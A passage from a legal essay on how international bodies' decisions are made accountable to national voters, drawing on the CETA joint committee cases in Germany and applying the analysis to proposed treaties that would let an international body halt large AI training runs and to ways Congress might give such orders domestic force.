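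Defenders also say that each government keeps a seat. A seat helps only if it carries real influence, which depends on the voting rule, and it helps the President more than Congress. Some add that a body with many member countries is harder for one interest group to capture, much as James Madison argued about large republics. McGinnis accepts this advantage but thinks ideological groups that work across borders face less scrutiny in such bodies.

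The defenders' best reply is that citizens also lose control when other countries' choices harm them. An Australian whose risk of skin cancer rises because American factories release ozone-depleting chemicals cannot vote against the American officials who allow it. An international body gives her government a say over those factories in exchange for giving the American government a say over Australian ones. She may end up with more control over her own life. McGinnis grants that cross-border pollution is a prime case for international decisions, but he regards common labour standards and tax rates as more contested. The reply therefore justifies an international body only to the extent that harm crosses borders. It also doesn't solve the problem of whom the Australian should blame when the body decides badly.

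McGinnis thinks the strongest counterargument to his own proposal is that voters' suspicion of foreigners already keeps legislators from delegating power abroad carelessly. He answers that politicians can present a delegation as protection against foreigners, for instance by saying that common labour standards will save American jobs, and that the novelty of such delegations will wear off. Voters' suspicion can also settle on the wrong issue, as it did in the WHO dispute, where warnings about lockdowns drowned out the better complaint about treating a state's silence as acceptance.

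### How voting rules change the objection

McGinnis suggests setting up a council of member governments that could overrule an international official by a qualified majority. Whether voters could then hold anyone responsible would depend on how the council voted.

| Voting rule | Example | What voters can hold their own government responsible for |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | The joint committee of the EU–Canada trade agreement, on which each side must agree | Every decision, because their government could have stopped it |
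| A veto for some members | The Security Council | In the five permanent members, every decision. Elsewhere, only how their government voted, if it had a seat |
| Weighted majority | The Council of the EU, for most decisions | How their minister voted, but not always the result |
| Simple majority | The UN drugs commission | How their delegate voted, if their country has one of the 53 seats |
| Effect unless blocked | The IEA's oil-sharing procedure | A failure to object, although their government may have lacked the votes to block the measure |

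Requiring unanimity answers the objection most clearly when a body adopts something new, but it works much less well for undoing old decisions. Voters can elect a government that opposes a measure and still be bound by it, as with UN sanctions that have no expiry date. Unanimity also lets the voters of one country obstruct the voters of all the others, so it suits bodies that take few urgent decisions.

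Under majority voting, a minister who voted against a measure can honestly say so at home. But a minister who voted for it, or traded his vote for something else, can also blame the other ministers. Voters can tell the difference only if the body publishes how each member voted. Weighted voting is fairer in another way, because it gives the voters of large countries more influence than one vote per state does, but it does not help voters on the losing side remove anyone from office.

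A rule weakens accountability most when it lets a measure take effect unless enough governments block it, because no minister has to vote in favour. Each government can say it merely failed to stop the others. The same feature makes the rule useful in an emergency, since no government can delay the measure by refusing to attend.

A deadline for objections need not have this effect. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)178* (2024) describes the EU–Canada committee's written procedure, which gives members a time limit for raising concerns about a proposal. But both sides must first agree to decide in writing, according to a German text from the Commission, so neither side's silence can count as its consent.

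### Germany and the committee in the Canadian trade agreement

A country's voters can lack a veto even when an international body decides by unanimity. This became the main democratic complaint in Germany about the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA), which the EU and Canada signed in October 2016.

The agreement set up a Joint Committee, co-chaired by Canada's trade minister and the EU's trade commissioner. The committee can amend the protocols and many of the annexes, and together the protocols and annexes make up most of the agreement's text. It can also extend the agreement to new categories of intellectual property and adopt interpretations that bind the tribunals hearing investors' claims against governments. Its decisions bind both sides, "subject to the completion of any necessary internal requirements and procedures". The agreement provides that each side "may approve"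 a decision to amend an annex, which leaves it unclear whether the decision can take effect without approval.

About 193,000 people asked the Federal Constitutional Court to stop the German government from approving the agreement. The group representing the left-wing party Die Linke in the Bundestag, Germany's elected parliament, also sued. Citizens could bring the case because the court reads the right to vote as a right to real influence over government, and that right would mean little if other bodies took over the Bundestag's powers.

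In its first ruling, on 13 October 2016, the Federal Constitutional Court (2016) noted that the committee consists of representatives of the EU and Canada, so Germany has no seat. German ministers could influence it only through the Council of the EU, where member governments set the position that the EU's representative must take, normally by qualified majority. A German minister could therefore vote against a change and be outvoted, and the EU's representative would then agree to it. Germany could not block the change itself, because the veto in the committee belonged to the EU. German voters who opposed the change could remove their minister, but he would have opposed it too.

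The judges refused to block the agreement, because even a temporary failure would have done severe political damage that might be irreversible. The Federal Constitutional Court instead set three conditions for provisional application, under which the EU and Canada would use parts of CETA before every country had ratified it:

- Provisional application could cover only subjects that indisputably fell within the EU's powers.
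- The committee's decisions needed sufficient democratic legitimacy until the court gave its final ruling.
- Germany had to be able to end provisional application by itself.

The judges suggested that the Council could meet the second condition by settling the EU's position unanimously, as governments had already done under an air transport agreement with the United States.

The government got most of this through statements in the Council's minutes of 28 October. In statement 19, the Council and the member states said they would adopt positions "by common accord" where a committee decision fell within the member states' powers. The Commission, which makes the proposals, added that it did not intend to propose any amendment or binding interpretation until the German case was over. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected a second round of applications that December. IISD's *Only a Brief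 Pause for Breath*, a commentary on the October ruling, pointed out a drawback of the court's solution, which is that it in effect gives every EU member state a veto over the committee.

In its final order of 9 February 2022, the court rejected the complaints. It wrote that German authorities might have no direct influence on the committee, and that it still appeared doubtful whether the committee's decisions would meet the democratic standard in the German constitution. It did not have to settle the question, because it held that statement 19 required the consent of Germany's representative in the Council.

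The statement's wording covers only decisions within the member states' powers, but the judges relied on its drafting history and context to extend it to any position on a committee decision. They ruled only on provisional application and dismissed the challenge to the finished agreement as premature, so the order does not settle whether the committee could lawfully operate permanently without a German veto.

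The Bundestag approved CETA on 1 December 2022 by 559 votes to 110 (Bundestag, 2022). It also passed a resolution telling the government to report on how the agreement was working, continuously and as early as possible. Some members who voted for the agreement had serious misgivings about its protection of investors. They said they backed the resolution partly because it preserved the Bundestag's influence over later changes in areas that belong to the member states (*Persoenliche Erklaerung zur Ratifikation des Freihandelsabkommens CETA*, 2022). The upper house consented two weeks later (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zu dem Umfassenden Wirtschafts- und Handelsabkommen (CETA)*, 2022). Ten other EU countries had still not ratified the agreement in February 2024 (Global Affairs Canada, 2024).

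The committee has since used one of the powers that worried the judges. On 5 March 2026 it adopted a binding interpretation under which non-discriminatory measures to protect the environment or the climate do not breach two of the agreement's main investor protections. IISD's *CETA Joint Committee Adopts Binding Interpretation to Protect Climate and Environmental Measures* (2026) praises this as a way to modernise treaties "without the political cost of full renegotiation". Critics could quote the same phrase against the committee, because political cost is how voters make governments answer for what they agree to. However, this change gave legislatures more freedom, and it was hardly a surprise, since the Austrian parliament had received the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be adopted* (2024) more than two years earlier.

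### Using an international body to get round parliament

McGinnis worries that a President cannot control international officials. Other critics worry that the President controls too much, because his delegate helps to make a decision abroad and his officials then carry it out at home. Lord Hope made this second complaint about British ministers in *Ahmed*. Keeping a national seat on the international body answers McGinnis's worry but makes the second problem worse.

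Hathaway's *Presidential Power over International Law* documents how far American Presidents had moved away from working with Congress on international commitments by 2009. Each year, the State Department reported 200 to 300 executive agreements, which Presidents conclude without the Senate's two-thirds vote, and the country ratified about 20 treaties. Roughly four-fifths of its international commitments rested on authority that Congress had granted in advance, sometimes decades earlier. Congress typically heard about an agreement only after it was in force.

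These are mostly agreements between governments, not decisions of an international body, but a statute that lets the President carry out a body's future decisions has the same weakness. Congress votes once, before it knows what the body will decide. As Gorsuch warned in the tariff case, the President can veto any bill to take the power back, and a President in a second term no longer has to seek re-election.

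Hathaway would keep domestic delegation. Federal agencies must publish proposed rules, take public comments and defend the final rules in court, and she argues that these duties have partly solved the accountability problem for domestic rules. These duties mostly do not apply to international agreements. She proposes similar notice and comment for agreements that Presidents make alone, and quicker votes in Congress on the rest.

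Governments usually object that such checks weaken their negotiators. Hathaway quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued the reverse. If other governments know that the American delegate can concede anything, they will wait for him to do so, but if he needs approval at home, he can credibly refuse. This works best when the other governments need American consent, because a delegate who can be outvoted gains much less from being able to refuse.

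### What parliaments do about it

The strictest control is a binding mandate. Danish ministers must present their position on important EU proposals to the parliament's European Affairs Committee before they vote in Brussels, and cannot go ahead if parties with a majority of seats object. Congress similarly made the health secretary's recommendation binding on the American delegate who votes on psychotropic drugs, although that instruction comes from a minister, not from legislators. Under a mandate, voters know in advance what their delegate will do, but compromise is harder, particularly when several delegates have conflicting instructions.

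Germany has a softer form of parliamentary control. The Bundestag (2022) stated in its CETA resolution that the agreement's later development counts as an EU matter under the constitution, which gives parliament extensive rights to information and participation. The government must take the Bundestag's opinion into account, but may depart from it for important reasons of foreign policy.

Under prior approval, the delegate cannot say yes until legislators have voted. Belgium's constitution gives its regions a say in treaties on subjects they control, and in October 2016 the region of Wallonia, with about 3.6 million people, refused to let the Belgian government approve CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada. As a result, EU trade ministers could not adopt the decisions on CETA as planned on 18 October. After further negotiations, Wallonia indicated on 27 October that it would give its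 authorisation, and the Council went ahead the next day. The Walloon parliament had controlled Belgium's position in Brussels and delayed by ten days an agreement between Canada and an EU of more than 500 million people.

Congress also requires American delegates to get its approval in advance. By law, nobody may consent to a change in the United States' quota at the IMF, which determines its financial contribution and much of its voting power, unless Congress authorises it. In December 2010 the fund's governors agreed to double quotas, but the change needed 85 per cent of the votes and the United States held about 17 per cent, so it could not take effect without American consent. Congress did not authorise it until December 2015, and was clearly responsible for the five-year delay.

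When a decision cannot wait for a vote, legislators can let it take effect with an expiry date. An American oil-allocation rule under the IEA agreement lapses within 12 months, so a President who wants it to continue must issue a new one and defend it. An expiry date in the international decision itself does more, because it removes the main drawback of unanimity, which is that one government can block repeal. A government that wants the measure to continue must win the others' consent again, and voters who dislike the measure can elect a government that will refuse.

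## How the objections apply to an international order to halt AI training

No international body can order a company to stop training an AI model, so for now the objections apply only to proposals. Two detailed drafts come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. Its leaders expect that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a draft treaty with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published that November, contains a second draft that shares much of the first one's wording.

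### What the drafts would allow

Both drafts ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). That is slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded this limit by mid-2025. A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of a finished model.

Governments must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before they start, and the international body may monitor the runs. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10²² FLOP in roughly a week. Smaller runs need no approval.

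The body can also pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the body considers it safe to continue. The body's Director-General can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it.

The drafts differ mainly in who controls the body:

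| | Treaty published with the book | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China, which may admit others |
| Council votes | Mostly a simple majority | Both must agree, and each can veto the technical staff's decisions |
| Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Silence for 30 days counts as approval, but the body can extend the period without limit | An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve in writing |
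| Amendments | Any party can block one | They take effect when the council agrees |

### From the order to the company

Both drafts place their duties on governments, which promise to ban large training runs and allow none in their jurisdictions. An American court would probably read this as a promise to act later, as the Supreme Court read the UN Charter in *Medellín*. Scher and colleagues seem to expect that, since they cite the statutes Congress passed to carry out the chemical weapons and ozone treaties.

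Congress would need to pass a new statute before the government could enforce an international order to halt AI training. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that no federal agency has authority to restrict the development of advanced models in general. They also think the Defense Production Act, which lets Presidents secure supplies for national defence, is too risky a basis for such restrictions. They are certain that the major questions doctrine would apply, so Congress would have to grant the power clearly. A Security Council resolution would probably not provide this authority, because Congress wrote the UN Participation Act for dealings with foreign countries, not for what an American company does in its own data centre.

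Most of the constitutional argument would therefore concern that statute, especially whether an American official could refuse to apply an order. The drafts leave little room for refusal, because a government would be in breach if it let a training run continue while deciding whether to apply an order to pause it.

Scher and colleagues list "remote deactivation capabilities" among the ways of checking how companies use their chips. These would let the council disable chips when nobody can verify compliance, so a company's hardware could stop working without any order from its own government. The American member of the council would have to agree first, but he would still need a statute authorizing him to help disable private property.

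### The easiest and hardest powers to defend

No court has considered a body like this, so any ranking of its powers is an inference from cases about other bodies. Judging by those cases, the flat ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP is the least open to constitutional objection, because it is a fixed commitment that an inspector can check. Training compute is only a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what models can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training. The roughness of the threshold is a weakness in the policy, but legislatures often choose crude rules because they are easy to enforce.

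Monitoring is nearly as safe, provided that inspectors only look and report. The chemical weapons inspectors set a good precedent for that.

The power to change the thresholds is harder to defend. The drafters want it because better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10²² FLOP what takes 10²⁴ today, and a ban with a fixed threshold would not cover it. The drafts would restrict research to slow this trend, but their drafters do not count on stopping it completely.

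Neither draft says how far the body may move the thresholds. The body could lower them enough to cover university laboratories, or raise them enough to permit training that senators thought they had voted to prohibit. A statute that made it a crime to exceed any threshold the body set would work like the drug law, under which a UN vote can define a new offence. If an American agency had this power, the aim of preventing superintelligence might well be a sufficient intelligible principle. Gorsuch would ask who had decided how much AI progress the country should give up, and the answer would be the international council.

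The pause order is the most exposed to constitutional objections of the powers that both drafts contain. Neither draft specifies tests or failing scores that define "worrisome", or what would make a paused run safe again. The order also has no expiry date. Because it can cover a class of runs, the body could halt every company's runs that use a particular training method, which would amount to making a general rule. If Congress gave such orders automatic force, it would hand an open-ended policy judgment to people it cannot supervise.

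Other countries would treat the same order differently. Britain's Parliament could give the order domestic force by legislating in words clear enough to satisfy *Ahmed*. A Dutch court might find the FLOP limit definite enough to apply to individuals, but because the drafts require governments to impose the limit, the court would probably not apply it without a Dutch statute.

### Thirty days before a vote

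The Director-General's emergency power is narrower than the pause order because it expires, but it lets one person change the rules for every developer before any government votes.

Suppose a company has used 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a permitted run when the Director-General lowers the ban's threshold to 10²³ FLOP. The company must stop. If the council rejects the change a month later, the company can start again, but it will have paid for a month of idle chips and staff, and the articles on training provide no compensation.

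The council's refusal at the end of the month does not cure this. If American law follows the thresholds automatically, an international official will already have made American law for 30 days. The November agreement gives each council member a general veto over the technical staff, so an American veto might end an emergency change early, although the text does not say so. Even a veto within hours would come after the rule had taken effect. In *Consumers' Research*, by contrast, the FCC reviewed the private company's figures before it announced a rate.

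Defenders can point out that judges tolerate brief emergency measures. In *Ahmed*, Lord Rodger would have accepted a short-lived Order if Parliament soon replaced it. But the ministers who made that Order would have had to answer to Parliament, whereas the Director-General answers to no single legislature. Neither draft's emergency clause stops him from issuing a new change on the 31st day.

### Inspectors who can say no

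In the book's treaty, the council needs a two-thirds majority to appoint or recall the Director-General, so the United States could not appoint or remove him alone. Under the November agreement, the United States could block his appointment but would need China's consent to dismiss him. If his orders bound American companies directly, he would do much of the work that Chief Justice Roberts described as executive in *Slaughter*, but the President could not remove him.

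The American veto in the November agreement partly substitutes for the power to fire officials. A President who cannot fire an official but can cancel the official's decisions still has considerable control, and voters can blame the President for failing to use it. No court has decided whether that would satisfy the Constitution.

The United States can veto the technical staff's decisions, but it cannot use that veto when an inspector withholds approval, because there is no decision to veto. In the November agreement, a run above 10²² FLOP cannot begin until inspectors representing the United States and China, both physically present, have approved it in writing. Either inspector may refuse or demand changes. A Chinese official could therefore prevent an American company from training a fairly small model in Texas by declining to sign.

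This power looks more open to constitutional challenge than any the two drafts share, although that is again an inference. Unlike the chemical weapons inspectors, who could not forbid anything, the Chinese inspector would have to approve work inside the United States for it to be lawful, and nobody in the American government would have appointed him. His role also resembles what troubled the Supreme Court in *Carter Coal*, since he would work for a government whose companies compete with the one he was inspecting.

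Defenders would point out that an American inspector would have the same power over Chinese developers. This reciprocity is a strong reason for a President to sign the agreement, because each country wants that assurance from the other. But the Appointments Clause has no exception for reciprocal arrangements, so defenders would have to rely on Golove's argument that the clause covers only people who hold an American office.

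### The developer's chance to answer

Neither draft gives a company a right to a hearing. In the book's treaty, *Article IV* lets governments complain about excessive delay in reviewing a planned training run, but offers no appeal against a refusal or a pause. Only governments can start the November agreement's dispute procedure. A developer that thought the body had misread a test would need its government to take up the case, as people on the Al-Qaida list did before 2006.

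The developer could check the evidence against it more easily than Kadi could, because most of it would come from the developer's own model, which it could test again. The evidence against Kadi was in other governments' files. But the body might keep its tests secret so that developers could not train models to pass them. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, governments would receive at most a summary of the results.

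Most courts would probably accept a hearing after the halt. The EU's judges let governments freeze money before a hearing because a warning would allow people to move it, and a warning could let a developer finish a run or copy the model. The hearing would have to come soon, though, because a pause has no time limit and a company could lose its market long before anyone decided that its model was safe.

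In the United States, the company would also have to show that the halt took away something it was already entitled to. The Constitution requires due process before the government deprives anyone of life, liberty or property, and Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to specify what entitlement a developer has and when it begins. A company with an approved training run would have a stronger claim than one still waiting for approval. Under the book's treaty, 30 days of silence would count as approval, but the body can extend that period as often as it likes, so a company might never acquire an entitlement.

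Developers could also object on free-speech grounds. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow a licensing system if it had clear standards, quick decisions and judicial review. Takings law could also matter if the American government used eminent domain to gather AI chips into monitored sites, as Scher and colleagues suggest it might.

Under one definition in the November agreement, anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the agreement's limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". As a rule between governments, this saves the international body from having to argue about motives. Congress could not safely copy the rule into a criminal law that made intent part of the offence, because the Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not tell jurors to presume a defendant's intent.

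Researchers might need legal protection more than companies do. The agreement suggests that American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, and that the body could track their jobs. Somebody wrongly put on a list of these people would be in much the same position as the men in *Ahmed*, and would have fewer lawyers than an AI company.

### Leaving and losing votes

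Defenders of international bodies usually answer the sovereignty objection by saying that a country can leave. *Article XV* of the book's treaty allows withdrawal on 12 months' notice if a country decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months, it must surrender its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. The other parties may take "Protective Actions" against it after it leaves if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. The November agreement has almost the same clause, and its list of Protective Actions includes cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes.

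A country could therefore leave, but without the means to resume training, which was probably its reason for leaving. The drafters' reason for this is that if any member could resume training the day after it left, the others would be foolish to rely on its promise. Hathaway accepts that leaving may have consequences, so the clause does not obviously contradict her account of sovereignty, but it brings the agreement close to the kind of treaty she thinks states should not join.

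Congress could still pass a law like the Byrd Amendment that lets American companies ignore a particular halt, and American courts would follow it. But under the November agreement, other governments may take Protective Actions against members as well as outsiders, so disobeying a single order could have much worse consequences than importing Rhodesian chrome did.

Voters would have different complaints under the two drafts. The book's council seeks consensus for up to 24 hours before voting on a change to the thresholds. With the minimum ten members present, six votes could then set the limit for every member country. The United States would have one vote and no veto, so Americans could hold their President responsible for how his delegate voted but often not for the result. An exemption, such as one for medical technology, needs a two-thirds vote, so tightening the general limit would be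 easier than exempting a useful project from it.

Amendments to the book's treaty are better protected. Under *Article XIV*, an amendment that the council recommends passes if no party rejects it within 90 days. Silence counts as consent, as it does under the WHO's rules, but one rejection would stop the amendment for everyone, whereas a country that rejects changes to the Health Regulations exempts only itself. This protection does not cover changes to definitions and thresholds, because the treaty does not class them as amendments.

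The November agreement serves American voters better at first, since the council cannot act without their government's consent. It serves them less well if they later change their minds. A President elected on a promise to end a pause that his predecessor had accepted would need the technical staff to find the training run safe, and China could veto that finding.

The council can also amend the November agreement by itself, and the change takes effect when both members agree. If the Senate had approved the original text, the President's delegate could later agree to change its basic obligations without the Senate's approval. The treaty-making objection is stronger here than against annual quotas, because the council would be changing the treaty rather than applying it.

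People in other countries would have much less say. The council may invite selected governments to its discussions but not to vote, so a French or Canadian developer would be following rules made by the United States and China. France's Constitutional Council would very likely require a constitutional amendment before France joined either body, since other members could outvote France in one and France would have no seat in the other. German judges doubted that a committee with no German member met their democratic standard. They relied on Germany's veto in the EU to let CETA proceed, and the November agreement has no equivalent veto.

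### The reply from necessity

The main defence of such a body is that a halt works only if everyone halts. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they think the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Governments would also want proof that their rivals had stopped, which a domestic law could not provide. On this view, a halt will last only if a common body checks compliance and adjusts the rules.

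This is a good answer to the question of why Congress should not act alone. It also meets part of the accountability objection, because Americans would gain some control over training in China that might harm them. But its premises are open to dispute. Many AI researchers think catastrophe is unlikely, and the race between the United States and China could look different after a few more years of progress. The drafters concede that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI and create some openings for authoritarian abuse.

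The need for a halt does not determine who may constitutionally order one. The US government also argued from necessity during the Depression, when it defended the law on industry codes. In *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court replied that "[e]xtraordinary conditions do not create or enlarge constitutional power." Under *Reid v. Covert*, putting the arrangement in a treaty would not remove the objection.

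The argument carries more legal weight when the question is whether the government may restrict somebody's rights. American judges consider how important the government's aim is before they allow a limit on speech, and a real emergency can justify acting before a hearing. France's constitution accepts limits on sovereignty that are necessary for peace. Under these rules, a government that could prove the danger would have a much better case, but it would still have to show that the official who gave the order had the authority to give it.

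Necessity also does not justify everything in the drafts. China would need to know that an American run had stopped, but if an American official could apply the order within hours, the order would not need to become American law the moment the Director-General signed it. The main difficulty with relying on a domestic official is that the official could refuse, and the drafters could cite the Byrd Amendment to show how easily the United States changes its mind. But inspectors in the data centre would see a refusal immediately, and the other parties could respond before the run had gone much further. The case for giving an international order direct domestic force therefore depends on how much harm a developer could do in those few hours or days.

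### Where governments stand in 2026

President Trump opposes any halt. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). The United States also rejected international oversight of AI at the Security Council that month. Barrett (2026) reported on 23 September, in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, that technology chief executives were urging the UN to act.

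Twenty nations have called for an international oversight body. Oversight could mean anything from publishing reports to stopping a training run, and most of these objections would not apply to a body that only published reports.

If a later US President signed something like the November agreement as a treaty, he would need the Senate's consent and then a statute. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the smaller body that legislates between the congress's annual sessions, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. The country's President then ratifies them following its decision. The Chinese constitution does not say whether treaties apply directly in domestic law.

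Chinese courts cannot strike down a treaty or statute as unconstitutional, so a Chinese developer could not raise these objections in court as an American one could. An American court might therefore release American companies from a halt that still bound Chinese ones. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask whether American courts would uphold the American statute.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a halt that Congress would impose by itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in developing the most advanced systems. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write safety rules, and developers would need federal approval before deploying such systems. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years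 in prison. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty" that would force them to dissolve, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

The bill avoids every objection that depends on a foreign decision-maker. Congress would order the pause, and the head of the new department would be a cabinet member whom the President could dismiss. Voters would therefore know whom to hold responsible. Only the ordinary objections about discretion and clarity would remain.

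Vagueness is the more serious problem. The sponsors' definition, as Common Dreams quotes it, covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", as well as AI that could destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports a summary that also covers systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Some models might fit the summary but not the quoted definition. American courts refuse to enforce criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they prohibit, and a developer risking 20 years in prison would have a strong argument that this one is too vague. The FLOP limits in the two international drafts are much clearer.

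The President could also end the bill's temporary pause early. The pause lasts until the department is operating and has established its safety rules and a process for reviewing models. A President who wanted to encourage superintelligence could therefore appoint a secretary to write weak rules quickly. The permanent ban would remain, but the same department would enforce it.

The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times. Even if it passed, other countries could keep training AI. To prevent that, the sponsors want the United States to seek international agreements, work with allies and use export controls. If China passed a matching law, neither country would have delegated authority to an international body, but each would have to check for itself whether the other was complying, and either could repeal its law without notice.

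## Ways to write the domestic statute, and what each costs in speed

Congress could give an international halt order force in American law through an automatic, mandatory or discretionary link, or through a trigger. With a discretionary link, it could require the President to make his own finding before ordering a halt. These choices affect how long a developer can keep training after the international body acts, and how likely an American court is to uphold the halt.

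### One training run under four statutes

In a hypothetical case, the United States has joined a treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Congress has passed a statute to carry it out. An American developer is using 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which inspectors have approved. At the rate Scher and colleagues give for these chips, the run takes about eight weeks. When it is half finished, the international body lowers the limit to 10²³ FLOP, and the developer has already used two and a half times the new limit.

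| Statute | When the run becomes unlawful | Who is answerable | What the developer can challenge | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Tuesday, when the body issues the change | The body, and Congress for passing the Act | Whether the Act is constitutional | Nondelegation: the body chose the limit and no American official had to agree |
| Mandatory | When the official signs, perhaps on Thursday | The official, who had no choice | Also whether he followed the Act and copied the change correctly | Accountability: the person who signs does not decide |
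| Discretionary | When the President signs, which could be Tuesday night or never | The President | Whether the Act gives him this power, and whether he made the finding it requires | Accountability: he can get from the body what Congress refused him |
| Trigger | Tuesday, if the body's decision matches the event that Congress described | Congress for the rule, the body for its timing | Whether the event happened | Nondelegation: the body's finding may be a policy judgment, not a fact |

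Under all four statutes, the developer cannot be punished for the first four weeks, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. The dispute is about the remaining four weeks. Each extra day adds about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 2 per cent of the run, so a delay until Thursday would matter little. But a company with 10,000 chips could do the whole run in about 13 hours, so a halt on Thursday would come too late. Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, because afterwards governments would also have to control how people use them.

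The automatic statute is the fastest, but Congress would have to decide how companies learn of a change. If the American government doesn't publish the change, a developer could commit a crime before its lawyers had heard of the new limit. The developer would also have no American decision to contest. International organisations usually have immunity from suit in American courts, so the developer would have to sue the officials who enforce the Act, or defend itself after they charged it.

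A statute that requires an official to adopt the international body's decision adds a day or two and gives a judge an American order to review. But the judge could not ask whether the lower limit was necessary, because the official never had to consider that. The official also cannot refuse the decision, and the power to refuse helped save the telephone fund at the U.S. Supreme Court (2025). The legal gain is therefore small.

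A statute that gives the President discretion can still work quickly. In April 2025, less than a week after imposing new tariffs, President Trump raised the rate on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 per cent, and the next day to 125 per cent. A President could halt the hypothetical training run just as fast. He could base his finding partly on information about declared training runs, which the technical staff under the November 2025 agreement would share with the United States and China.

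The tariffs also show how a discretionary statute can fail. The Supreme Court rejected them because the President's claim rested on "two words separated by 16 others" in an emergency law. A lower court had called them "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration". Three of the justices who ruled against the President added that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergency laws. A halt statute should therefore say explicitly that the President may stop the training of AI models, and should limit which runs he can stop, how low he can set the threshold and how long the order lasts.

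Congress must also choose who makes the finding. Judges can overturn a cabinet secretary's finding if it is unreasonable, but they review a President's finding much more lightly because the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs challenges to agency decisions, does not cover him. So a developer would have a better chance of overturning the finding if a secretary made it.

A President who agreed with the body every time would not necessarily be rubber-stamping its orders. In the telephone-fund case, some former commissioners said that the agency and the private company settled their differences informally before the company submitted its figures. The same could easily happen with halts, since the President's delegate would take part in the body's discussions.

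A trigger can be as fast as an automatic statute, but only for orders that Congress foresaw. Suppose the Act says that a limit of 10²³ FLOP applies once the body finds that developers can reach a specified level of ability with that much computation. The invented run then becomes unlawful on Tuesday. If the body chose 3 × 10²³ FLOP instead, the Act would not cover its decision. Congress could write several successive limits into the law, each triggered by a finding from the body, but a sudden advance could make them all outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2. After another such advance, a run of 10²³ FLOP would achieve what had taken about 7 × 10²³, so the lower limit would hardly be stricter than the old one.

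Whichever statute Congress chose, a developer that sued might not be able to resume its training run quickly. The courts that ruled against the tariffs paused their own rulings, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court decided the case on 20 February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A developer could similarly win long after its model had lost its commercial value. But judges do not have to pause their rulings, so other governments could not count on a legally doubtful halt staying in force during an appeal.

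### Why Congress cannot keep a veto for itself

Members of Congress might accept a broad halt statute more readily if they could easily cancel an unwise order, for instance by a vote of the House alone. Congress used to write vetoes like this into many laws, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled them out in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The Court cited a count of 295 such provisions in 196 statutes between 1932 and 1975.

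The Supreme Court treated the House's vote to deport Jagdish Chadha, whom the Attorney General had allowed to stay, as legislation because it had the "purpose and effect of altering the legal rights, duties, and relations of persons". Legislation must pass both houses and be presented to the President.

Involving the second house does not solve the problem if the President is left out. James Madison worried in 1787 that Congress might avoid the President's veto by calling a law a "resolution" or a "vote", and the Constitutional Convention added a clause to prevent this. Cancelling a halt would change what a developer may lawfully do, so both houses would have to pass the measure and send it to the President. A shortcut's usefulness is no defense. The Court accepted that the congressional veto might be useful, but wrote that convenience and efficiency "are not the primary objectives" of democratic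 government.

The Senate's treaty power may not be enough to support a statute that lets the Senate alone cancel a treaty body's orders. Approving treaties is one of four cases in which the Constitution lets a single house act alone, and the Court called these exceptions "narrow, explicit, and separately justified". The Constitution does not mention a power to cancel an order that the treaty's body issues years after the Senate approves the treaty.

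The Court left the rest of the immigration law in force, so the Attorney General kept his power and Congress lost its means of controlling it. The same could happen if Congress let the President enforce international halts on AI only on condition that the House could cancel them. A court might strike down that condition and leave the President's power in place.

### Additions that answer particular objections

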